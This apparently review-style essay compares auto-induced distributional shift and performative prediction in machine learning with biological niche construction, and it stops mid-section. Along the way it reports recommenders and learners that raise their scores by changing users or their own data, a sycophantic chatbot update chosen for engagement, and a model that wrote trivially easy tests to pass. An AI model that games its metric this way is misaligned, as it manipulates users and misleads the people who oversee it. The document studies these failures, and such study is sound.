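# Auto-induced distributional shift in AI systems compared with human niche construction

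## Systems that change their own inputs: the question and the background

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, usually by predicting clicks, viewing time or ratings. Suppose a news publisher uses one and scores it on how well it predicts what readers will click. On Monday the software puts an article about burglaries at the top of one reader's page. She reads it and becomes more worried about crime, which makes her more likely to open another crime story on Tuesday. She does, and the site logs both clicks. At the end of the week, engineers retrain the software on the log, and the new version ranks crime stories higher for her and for readers like her. Its predictions improve, partly because it has more data about her and partly because she has changed. The click log doesn't show how much each contributed.

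Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) start from much the same case in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. They call this change auto-induced distributional shift, which roughly means that the system's own behaviour changes the cases it meets.

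Librarians, friends and television advertisements all shape people's tastes. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Human-AI coevolution*, but argue that recommender systems have magnified several features of such influence at once. Every large platform uses them. The systems tailor their suggestions to each person, which makes the suggestions persuasive, and they leave a lasting record of what people saw and then chose. Engineers can retrain them quickly, with little human oversight, across an enormous number of users and products.

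Biologists study a similar loop called niche construction, in which organisms modify their own or each other's environments and so the selection acting on them. Beavers, for example, feel safest from predators in deep, slow water. *Beaver* (Brazier, Puttock and colleagues, 2020) reports that they typically build their dams on small streams, where the water may be too shallow for them (normally under 0.7 metres). The dam turns running water into a pond and pushes water sideways over the floodplain, which becomes wetland. It also slows the current enough for sediment to settle, at an average of about 5.4 centimetres a year in one British estimate, and over many years a pond can fill completely and turn into meadow. The dam, pond and lodge often outlast the beavers that made them. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) explains that, while they last,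 they affect which later beavers do well, with consequences for traits from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease.

A new version of the recommender learns from clicks that the old version helped to produce, much as a young beaver grows up in a pond that earlier beavers made. It is harder to tell whether the two cases are similar enough to support any prediction, and answering that requires some vocabulary from both fields.

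### How a learning system learns

A learning system is a program that gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data rather than from a programmer's explicit instructions. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes all learning, natural or artificial, as a process of selection that starts with a set of candidates and keeps the more successful ones. One of the textbook's examples is a rule that uses a student's average homework grade to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. Each candidate rule has a threshold and predicts a pass for anyone above it. Last year's grades and exam results make up the training set. Training is the search for the candidate that does best on that set, and the model is the rule it finds.

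A loss function makes "best" measurable by assigning a penalty to each kind of error. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong prediction and 0 to a right one, but Seldin stresses that the proper choice depends on the user. For a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000, a missed fire should count 1,500 times as heavily as a false alarm. In a more expensive house, the ratio would be higher and the best alarm would be different. People therefore choose the loss based on what matters to them, and the training procedure treats it as fixed.

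In symbols, let *h* be a rule, *X* an input, *Y* the true outcome and ℓ the loss function. The training loss of *h* on *n* cases is the plain average

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ).

The user cares about the expected loss, L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], which is the average loss over cases that have not come in yet. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likens it to the error one would see on an infinite stream of further examples from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly, so engineers hold back some of their data as a test set and use the error on that set as an estimate.

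The "same source" is the data distribution, which describes what inputs a learning system receives, how often, and with what outcomes. For the news site, it covers which readers visit and what each clicks when shown a given article. Deployment means using the trained model on new cases. Retraining means running the training procedure again on more recent data, the usual remedy when a model has become outdated.

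Most of the theory behind this practice assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) uses *p\** for the distribution of examples in training and *q\** for the distribution in deployment. Traditional theory assumes that the two are equal.

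Why assume something so plainly untrue of a news site? Because it buys a guarantee. Seldin compares training to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. A poor archer sometimes hits the bull's eye by luck, and the more poor archers there are in the line-up, the likelier it is that one of them gets the place. The i.i.d. assumption lets statisticians put a ceiling on the role of luck. With *M* candidate rules and *n* training cases, and a loss of 0 or 1 per case, the probability that any rule's expected loss exceeds its training loss by ε or more is at most

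M · e^(−2nε²).

For 100 rules, 2,000 cases and an ε of 0.05, that comes to less than 0.5 per cent. A firm that trains under these conditions can trust the record of the rule it picks.

The guarantee fails if the competition is held in different weather from the trial, and especially if the choice of archer changes the weather. Seldin says explicitly that such results do not apply where deployment creates a feedback loop, and gives the example of a computer network. Past data can predict congestion on a link, but if the operator uses the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the same effect on roads, where a forecast of light traffic draws drivers to the route and fills it. They also give an example of the opposite effect, in which a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays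 it prominently, which makes a click more likely. They observe that, until recently, the foundations of machine learning left out this kind of loop between model and data altogether.

The problem is easier to notice when a traffic forecast makes itself wrong than when a recommendation helps to produce its own click. The forecast soon shows up as an error, but the click is logged as a success and treated as one in the next round of training.

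*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) distinguishes adaptation to AI by individuals, institutions and other algorithms. Students may reorganise their studying around an AI tutor, so the tutor ends up serving a different population of learners. When an employer starts using software to screen applicants, candidates may rewrite their résumés and recruiters may adjust their criteria. Other AI systems also retrain in response, and the interaction can generate training data that no single designer planned.

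### Proxies

The publisher of the news site presumably wants readers to find the service worth having. The site's logs record clicks rather than satisfaction, so clicks serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. Nearly every learning system needs a proxy because training requires a numerical measure. But a click from a reader who opens an alarming headline and regrets spending five minutes on it counts as much as a click from one who learned something useful.

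Krueger and colleagues describe the resulting gap as a discrepancy between the performance metric and "what we really meant". In their example, the designers meant the system to predict the interests that users already had. The metric measured only accuracy, which a system can also improve by changing those interests. This complaint is narrower than the one about satisfaction, since a recommender could predict clicks exactly as intended and still leave its readers worse off.

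Economists have a well-known warning about proxies, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of work on predictions that change what they predict, quotes the law but does not reduce the whole subject to it. Goodhart's law brings to mind people who manipulate a measure on purpose, as when applicants work on whatever an admissions model rewards. Drivers who follow a suggested route change the traffic without trying to fool anyone. The reader of crime stories is in the same position, since she isn't trying to manipulate the recommender and may not know that it exists.

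### Selection, fitness and culture

Natural selection occurs when organisms of one kind differ from each other, pass some of those differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Traits that help in an environment then become more common there. Fitness is, roughly, how well an organism's traits equip it to survive and reproduce in its environment, though the exact definition has long been disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection that if fitness just means the rate of reproduction, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. One common reply treats fitness as a disposition, the number of offspring an organism could be expected to leave, which may differ from the number it actually leaves. On any of these readings, fitness depends on the organism's surroundings. A trait that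 helps an animal in a deep pond may be of little use in a shallow stream, so an animal that changes its surroundings can change which traits selection favors.

Culture is the knowledge, skills, beliefs and norms that people acquire from one another by imitation, language or teaching. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this transmission as a form of inheritance that runs in parallel with genetic inheritance. Genes come from parents, but a person can pick up a technique or a belief from a teacher, a friend, a book or the internet, so a useful or harmful practice can spread through a population well within a single generation.

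Humans have used culture to alter their surroundings more thoroughly than beavers have. Laland and colleagues mention agriculture, the domestication of livestock and migration into new climates, and they list climate change, deforestation and urbanisation as current problems produced by the same capacity. A culture can also alter the conditions for its own later ideas. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) discusses beaver dams, then technical standards and systems of norms, and then beliefs. Beliefs are a closer parallel to the news recommender than dams are, because the beliefs people already accept affect whom they trust and what they read, and so which new beliefs they will consider.

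### The question

Human cultures have changed their surroundings for millennia and have often repaired the resulting damage. Farmers who exhausted a field learned to rest it, and cities that polluted their drinking water built sewers. Some AI systems similarly shape the data they learn from. Does human history give reason to expect that somebody will detect and reduce the harm when this feedback loop causes any? Or should we expect these systems to drift towards scoring well while serving people badly, with their own effects helping to keep them in that state?

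Besides these two outcomes, a loop may do no harm at all, or it may do harm for years before anyone repairs it. The repair need not come from the software itself. People who could see and smell the problem paid for sewers, which did not develop from the water supply on their own. The human record might therefore bear on AI by showing something about feedback loops in general, or by showing only what people manage to do about them when they have the means and the motive.

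Few authors have asked exactly this question, though several come close. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a niche constructor because it reshapes the codebases on which it will later operate, and cites beavers and earthworms as precedents. The comparison emphasizes that AI systems modify the environment that shapes their successors, but leaves open whether the modifications turn out well. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026) considers both benefits and harms. It treats disruptive technologies as human niche construction, with societies as the constructors and technology as part of what they build, and argues that the harms fall unequally because people have unequal means of adapting.

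Direct evidence is also hard to get. Pedreschi and colleagues call the mutual influence of people and AI understudied. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which models recommenders that platforms periodically retrain on their users' choices, notes that platforms keep their data private, observation periods are short, and studies are difficult to reproduce. With so little direct observation, much of the reasoning depends on the analogy with niche construction, which in turn depends on definitions. These have to specify when a system has caused a change in its data, and what corresponds to an organism or its environment in the AI case. "Repair" is the hardest term to define, because a system that changes what people want may also change what they would think to complain about.

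## Auto-induced distributional shift: what it is and when a learner exploits it

Krueger and colleagues, who coined the term auto-induced distributional shift, define it as a change in a system's data distribution caused by the system's own predictions or behaviour. They cite an earlier case from medicine, in which a model predicted that patients with asthma faced a lower risk from pneumonia than other patients. The prediction fitted the records, but only because doctors had been treating asthmatics more aggressively. A hospital that relied on it and gave these patients less care would make their outcomes worse than those the model had learned from.

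Data distributions also shift for reasons unrelated to the software. Suppose engineers train a crash predictor on summer data. In winter its inputs include snowy roads, which weren't in its training set, but the predictor didn't cause the snow. The cause is harder to identify on the news site. If readers click on more burglary stories in November than in June, the recommender may have made them anxious, or there may have been more burglaries.

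The data distribution is the product of two factors,

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X),

where, for the news site, *X* is the reader who visits and *Y* is the article she clicks. Covariate shift is a change in P(X). An outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. No individual reader has changed, but the outlet has a different audience, and perhaps a more predictable one. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same reader now clicks on different things. Krueger and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect: people who have already seen a fake news story are more likely to think it accurate, and presumably more interested in stories like it.

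Sometimes the shift is the purpose of the system. A driver who hears a collision alert brakes, and the predicted crash doesn't happen. If the alert works well, its data will contain fewer crashes and its warnings will keep turning out wrong. Krueger and colleagues judge a shift by whether it serves the goal behind the system. By that standard, the collision alert's shift is welcome, unlike the news recommender's. The score alone can't show whether a shift is welcome, because a crude measure of accuracy would count every prevented crash as an error.

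### Incentives: absent, present, revealed, pursued

In this vocabulary, a task creates an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour would raise the score. The term doesn't imply that the software wants anything. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict only when some types of reader are more predictable than others, because losing the less predictable types would then raise its accuracy.

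An incentive for a behaviour is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A recommender trained only to get the next click is not rewarded when difficult readers stay away next month, so the incentive to drive them off stays hidden. A revealed incentive is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. Even with the incentive revealed, a recommender may not drive readers off, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles do so, or because changing the interests of the readers who stay earns more reward.

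Engineers routinely hide incentives. For example, they keep the test set out of training because a model could do very well on it by memorising the answers. But whether an incentive stays hidden depends on the training procedure, which people change for many unrelated reasons. Hiding the incentive to change readers also doesn't stop a recommender from changing them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding this incentive to adding one to keep preferences fixed, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments, and a system shouldn't work against that.

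### Two unit tests

A recommender may leave its users unchanged because the incentive to change them is hidden, the model is too small, or training was too short. To rule out the last two explanations, Krueger and colleagues built two tasks simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive that training reveals. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on a piece of code. In each test, a learner can improve its score in the intended way or by changing its own future data, and it fails to the extent that it changes the data.

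The supervised-learning test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At every step the learner guesses two numbers, and the environment draws the true values from bell curves centred on zero. The loss is the squared error, so the intended answer is to guess zero for both. The loophole is that whenever the guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number loses all its variance at the next step, so a guess of zero for it will have no error.

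Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that guesses zero for both has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 at each step. If it instead guesses just over 0.5 for the second number, the expected loss on that number rises to about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so the total on the first step is about 2.25. After that, the loss on the first number disappears, and the total stays at about 1.25, below the 2 it would get by guessing zero, for as long as the learner keeps making the bad guess.

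Ordinary training does not find this because gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each guess to lower the current loss. On average, this moves the second guess back towards zero. The benefit of a nonzero second guess is a smaller error on a different number one step later, and the calculation does not connect that benefit to the guess that produced it.

Population-based training adds an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the task. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks them by performance, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Engineers use it to find good settings, but it also copies what the best learners have learned. A learner whose second guess happens to be above 0.5 has a loss of 1.25 against the others' 2, so it will tend to rank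 near the top and be copied. This is selection among variants in much the biologist's sense, with copying in place of reproduction, and it requires no information about why a learner scored well.

The other test carries the same trade-off into reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that paid. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other (defecting), although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

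| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, whatever it did before, but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the immediate reward, a restriction known as myopia. A truly myopic agent should defect, and the test counts defection as a pass because cooperating is a way for the agent to improve its own future conditions.

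Without an outer loop, the ordinary algorithms almost always passed both tests. With population-based training they often failed, especially when the population was large (up to 1,000 learners) and the interval was short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that scores well by changing its data, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy that learner. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, so the failures came from the training method.

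Population-based training failed even with an interval of a single step, so the outer loop's longer measurement period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected a correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to have good conditions when agents are ranked. An agent that switches to defection earns 1/2 once and may be copied for it. On the next step, its own earlier defection reduces its payoff to −1/2, and it ranks below the cooperators.

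They checked each explanation with an algorithm that had only one of the two properties. An outer loop that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. This method keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent mostly repeats its previous action, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In 3 of 5 runs, cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90 per cent.

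The Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger batch, 10 of 30 runs failed the test, and all 10 failures needed a special start. The researchers gave the agent an artificial record of one unrewarding defection and set its initial state to cooperation. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect.

### The toy news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user chooses what to click based on her current interests. Her type's interest in the top article then rises slightly, which is concept shift. Her type's loyalty, which governs how often such users visit, changes in proportion to their interest in that article, which is covariate shift.

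Both kinds of shift are thus built into the simulation and occur with either training method, so the experiment could only show whether an outer loop made them faster or larger. In each of 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and compared plain training with training that added an outer loop, which copied the most accurate learners every 10 steps. The outer loop raised accuracy faster, made users' interests drift sooner and further, and sped up the change in the mix of users, which typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

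The extra drift appeared only at accuracies above 60 per cent. Below that, the outer loop was associated with less shift than plain training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But high accuracy could also be partly a result of the shift, because an audience made up of one type is easier to predict. The findings held only when the simulated audience began roughly evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than individual tastes did. Real news sites may not meet either condition.

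The same experiments tested a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through the copies of the environment, moving to a different one at every step. If a learner lowers its own score by cooperating or guessing above 0.5, the benefit goes to another learner, the one that arrives next, so the outer loop ranks the first learner lower. In the unit tests, context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where cooperation was still as high as 20 per cent.

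Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. With the outer loop running, it didn't significantly change the speed or size of the drift, and without the outer loop it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the technique doesn't suit this environment because the simulated audiences become less alike over time, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for the next. Real audiences presumably differ at least as much.

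### Product testing as an outer loop

Internet companies usually try a new version of a recommender in an A/B test, which gives the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another. They keep whichever version scores better on their metrics and start the next round from it. If a version has made its users easier to please by the end of the test, its score will include that effect.

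Google has automated much of this process at YouTube. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one AI agent that proposes changes to the ranking model throughout the day and screens them on logged data. Another picks the most promising candidates for tests on live viewers and drops those that perform poorly. Human engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers worked by hand. *AgentX* (2026) presents a similar system that learns from delayed A/B results, with human review and automatic vetoes, and *RecHarness* (2026) lists several more.

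YouTube's loop has less control over its candidates than population-based training does, because it passes on code and settings and then trains a model for each candidate. Krueger and colleagues single out the copying of learned parameters as giving an outer loop unusual power. But YouTube's agents can rewrite the reward that the ranking model trains on. One change that reached viewers added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, and raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 per cent. Such gains show that the loop finds higher scores, but not whether it does so by predicting viewers better or by changing them.

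How much such testing rewards a version for changing its users depends on whether the same people receive it each day. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (Li and Yu, 2024) describes two designs in use at YouTube. In a "user" experiment, each person stays with one version throughout. In a "user-day" experiment, every version gets a fresh set of people daily, which works much like context swapping. If a version makes someone keener on crime stories today, a different version will probably serve her tomorrow. Fresh users also give more precise results. Running the experiment for fourteen days instead of one would narrow the margin of error by about 73 per cent with fresh users, whereas with the same users it narrowed by only 24 per cent for the number of people active each day. Engineers choose fixed users when they want to measure the effects of weeks of exposure, and in that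 design a version keeps whatever it gains by changing people.

Google's search advertising team combined both designs to measure such changes. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) compared people who had seen a new version for months with people who saw it for one day and otherwise got the old one. Since both groups had the same version on the day of comparison, any difference in their behaviour came from past exposure. The team found that people became less willing to click on ads after seeing poor ones, and more willing after seeing good ones. Partly as a result, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the long tests revealed an incentive to change users, and Google pursued it by showing fewer ads. An outer loop with a long horizon can therefore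 serve users well when its metric aligns with their interests.

At OpenAI in April 2025, test users' preferences conflicted with staff judgment about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers created many candidate updates and tried a handful on real users. People preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people, but the company released it anyway. Users complained of absurd flattery, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the positive signals from test users decided the matter.

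HH may have won without changing anyone, simply because people like flattery from the first reply. But a company that selects versions for daily return is already selecting for covariate shift, because who comes back, and how often, is part of the data distribution. Firms that keep whichever version raises engagement act as an outer loop. The loop is weak where tests last a few days or reshuffle their users, and stronger where the same people stay with one version for months. None of these cases shows that a version won because it changed its users' tastes. Showing that would take the kind of comparison Google made for ads.

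### Later work on incentives and influence

Researchers have since proposed myopic training as a safety method. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. They prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write trivially easy tests. The model trained with the myopic method scored lower on the measured reward, but its code did better on independent, high-quality tests.

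The overseer has to judge the action in advance. If approval depends on what happens afterwards, the exploitation could return, much as it did when Krueger and colleagues put an outer loop around myopic learners. A company that trained its agents with advance approval and then kept those with the best user retention a month later would presumably bring the exploitation back.

The method also can't stop an exploit that is rewarded immediately. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which people often leave as they end a conversation. In a live test, the version that weighted these reactions most heavily received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline. Optimising too hard for Love reactions could also produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

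*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping both how far a system may shift a person's preferences over a given period and how fast. Someone then has to choose a baseline for measuring the shift. The paper suggests that for an educational system, the baseline might be the influence of a human tutor.

Such a limit could matter even where no learner exploits anything. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. The researchers then trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback, one from a 90 per cent Democratic audience and the other from a 90 per cent Republican one. On unseen questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12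 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model family. In a simulation that combined users' choice of model with training on their feedback, small initial differences between models attracted different audiences, whose feedback pushed the models further apart. Each model simply adapted to its own users' feedback, with no outer loop rewarding it for dividing the public.

Pooling the feedback from all users largely stopped the divergence. In a small model that Törnberg and colleagues ran once per condition, disagreement fell from 31.9 per cent with separate feedback to 3.8 per cent with full pooling. Pooling cuts the link between a model's own audience and its training, whereas context swapping leaves a learner's effect on its environment in place and passes the benefit to another learner. Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as a stress test, far more extreme than any estimate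 of how users sort themselves today. They have not yet shown that real users would notice the resulting differences and switch models because of them.

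## Performative prediction: where retraining on one's own effects leads

Törnberg and colleagues simulated chatbots that diverged just from being retrained on their own users' feedback, so it matters where retraining ends. A model may change less each time until it settles, possibly in a bad state, or it may keep adjusting to data that its previous version shifted.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these questions a mathematical form. (Two of the four authors, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, later wrote the survey with the traffic and video examples.) Their central device is the distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying the model with those parameters. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

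PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

Each z is one case, such as a reader and her click. The parameters appear twice in the formula because changing the model changes both how it scores on a given case and which cases arrive.

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised form of retraining called repeated risk minimisation, in which a firm deploys a model, collects unlimited data, fits the best model to those data and deploys that one next:

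θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θₜ).

If this process stops, it stops at a stable model. An engineer can check for stability using data from a single deployment. Certifying the optimum is much harder, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, because one would have to know how every other model would do on the data its own deployment would have produced.

In the basic framework, the data distribution depends only on the currently deployed model, not on earlier ones. This assumption fits loan applicants who adjust to a bank's current rules better than it fits a reader whose tastes have built up over years.

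### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. Before each toss the model sees a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

The number μ measures how much X affects the result regardless of the forecast, and ε measures how strongly the forecast shifts the result toward what it predicts. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

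Suppose that μ and ε are both 0.2. If forecasts had no influence, the coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time when X = 1, and the best model would be θ = 0.2. Once engineers deploy that model, its forecasts raise the chance of heads to 74 per cent. They retrain and get θ = 0.24, which raises the chance a little more. The next rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the forecast and the actual chance of heads are both 75 per cent. The performative optimum is higher, at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

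| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance when X = 1 | Loss from the coin's randomness | Loss from a wrong forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimum's forecast is further from the true probability than the stable model's. It puts the chance of heads at 83.3 per cent when the true figure is about 76.7. The exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which accounts for the entire improvement in score over the stable model. This one-parameter example contains the same incentive that worried Krueger and colleagues in recommenders.

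People care about many of the outcomes that models predict, and often act on predictions of them. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) discuss models that estimate how likely a patient is to die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. By contrast, when a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, the prediction can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, making the prediction wrong.

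The coin can also represent the readmission case if ε is −0.2, so that a higher forecast of heads makes heads less likely. Retraining then settles at θ = 0.167, which correctly forecasts a 66.7 per cent chance of heads when X = 1. The optimum is θ = 0.143, which forecasts 64.3 per cent when the true chance is 67.1 per cent. If heads means a return to hospital, the model with the best score understates the danger to high-risk patients, and slightly more of them return than under the retrained model.

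Stability and optimality are defined without regard to whether the outcomes are good for anyone. A stable model may maintain a self-reinforcing proxy optimum, where the score is high but the goal is missed. The equations can't reveal this because they don't include the goal. A designer can add a goal to the loss only through another proxy, such as a penalty for every readmission.

### When retraining settles down

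Whether retraining converges depends largely on how far the data move when the model moves. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of soil and finds the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models. In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 shifts 2 per cent of the probability from one face to the other, so the sensitivity is 0.2, the same ε as before.

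The theorem also places two conditions on the loss. It must be strongly convex, which means that its graph against the parameters is a bowl with at least a certain curvature, γ. It must also be smooth, which means that its slope changes no more than β times as fast as the parameters or the data do. Under these conditions, if

ρ = εβ/γ

is less than 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by ρ or less. In the coin example β and γ are equal, so ρ is 0.2 and the gap to the stable point shrinks fivefold each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

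Strong curvature helps because the minimum of the loss then moves only slightly when the data shift a little. Without it, retraining can fail however weak the feedback is. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss of βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ. If θ starts even slightly above zero, y is positive and retraining sets θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The stable model is θ = 0, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

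Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss isn't smooth or if ρ is 1 or more. These are worst cases, and a particular system with either property may still converge.

Of these conditions, the one on sensitivity most plainly fails in practice. Suppose that the outcome is 1 whenever θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, with the largest possible error every time. Jumps like this occur whenever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold may receive extra help. Their actual chance of graduating jumps at the threshold, so a tiny change in a forecast can have a large effect.

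*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that even methods cleverer than plain retraining can't, in general, cope with strong feedback. When ρ is above 1, stable models still exist under mild conditions, but finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. No efficient general method is known for that problem. The difficulty appears at ρ just above 1 if the answer must be precise enough, and it remains even with a squared loss and data that respond linearly. The paper also proved, without any unproved assumption about which problems are hard, that any method that works by refitting models may need exponentially many refits.

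### Stable models can be the worst available

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models and performative optima lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the data. In the coin example they are 0.083 apart. However, L can be so large that every model under consideration falls within the bound.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and the data consist of a single value, z = εθ. With β and γ both 1 and ε at 0.75, ρ is below 1, so retraining is certain to converge. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, which brings it closer to zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

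A firm that starts with θ = 1 has a risk of −0.25, where lower is better. Its risk rises to about −0.14 after one round of retraining and about −0.08 after two. Each new model is the best possible one for the last batch of data, yet it leaves the firm worse off than the model before it. If the firm were free to use θ = 10, it could have a risk of −25, so there is no limit to how much retraining can raise its risk.

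The problem is that retraining treats z as fixed. A larger θ would have produced a larger z and a better score, but the data from the current model show only that θ is slightly too high for the current z. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and can't tell whether an idea would hold up elsewhere.

In this example the problem arises whenever ρ is between 1/2 and 1. Miller and colleagues proved that when ρ is 1/2 or less and the distribution map meets a further condition, the performative risk is itself bowl-shaped, so a firm can find the optimum by gradually improving its model. They also proposed a quicker method for some kinds of map, in which the firm deploys a range of models, estimates from the results how the data respond, and picks the model that should score best given those responses.

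This solves the firm's problem by having it learn how to influence people, which would be welcome in a collision alert but not in a news site scored only on accuracy. Ordinary retraining misses the optimum because it ignores this influence, and that can protect users.

### Accurate forecasts with little value

Social scientists debated such loops long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it, but they gave no practical way to find such a forecast.

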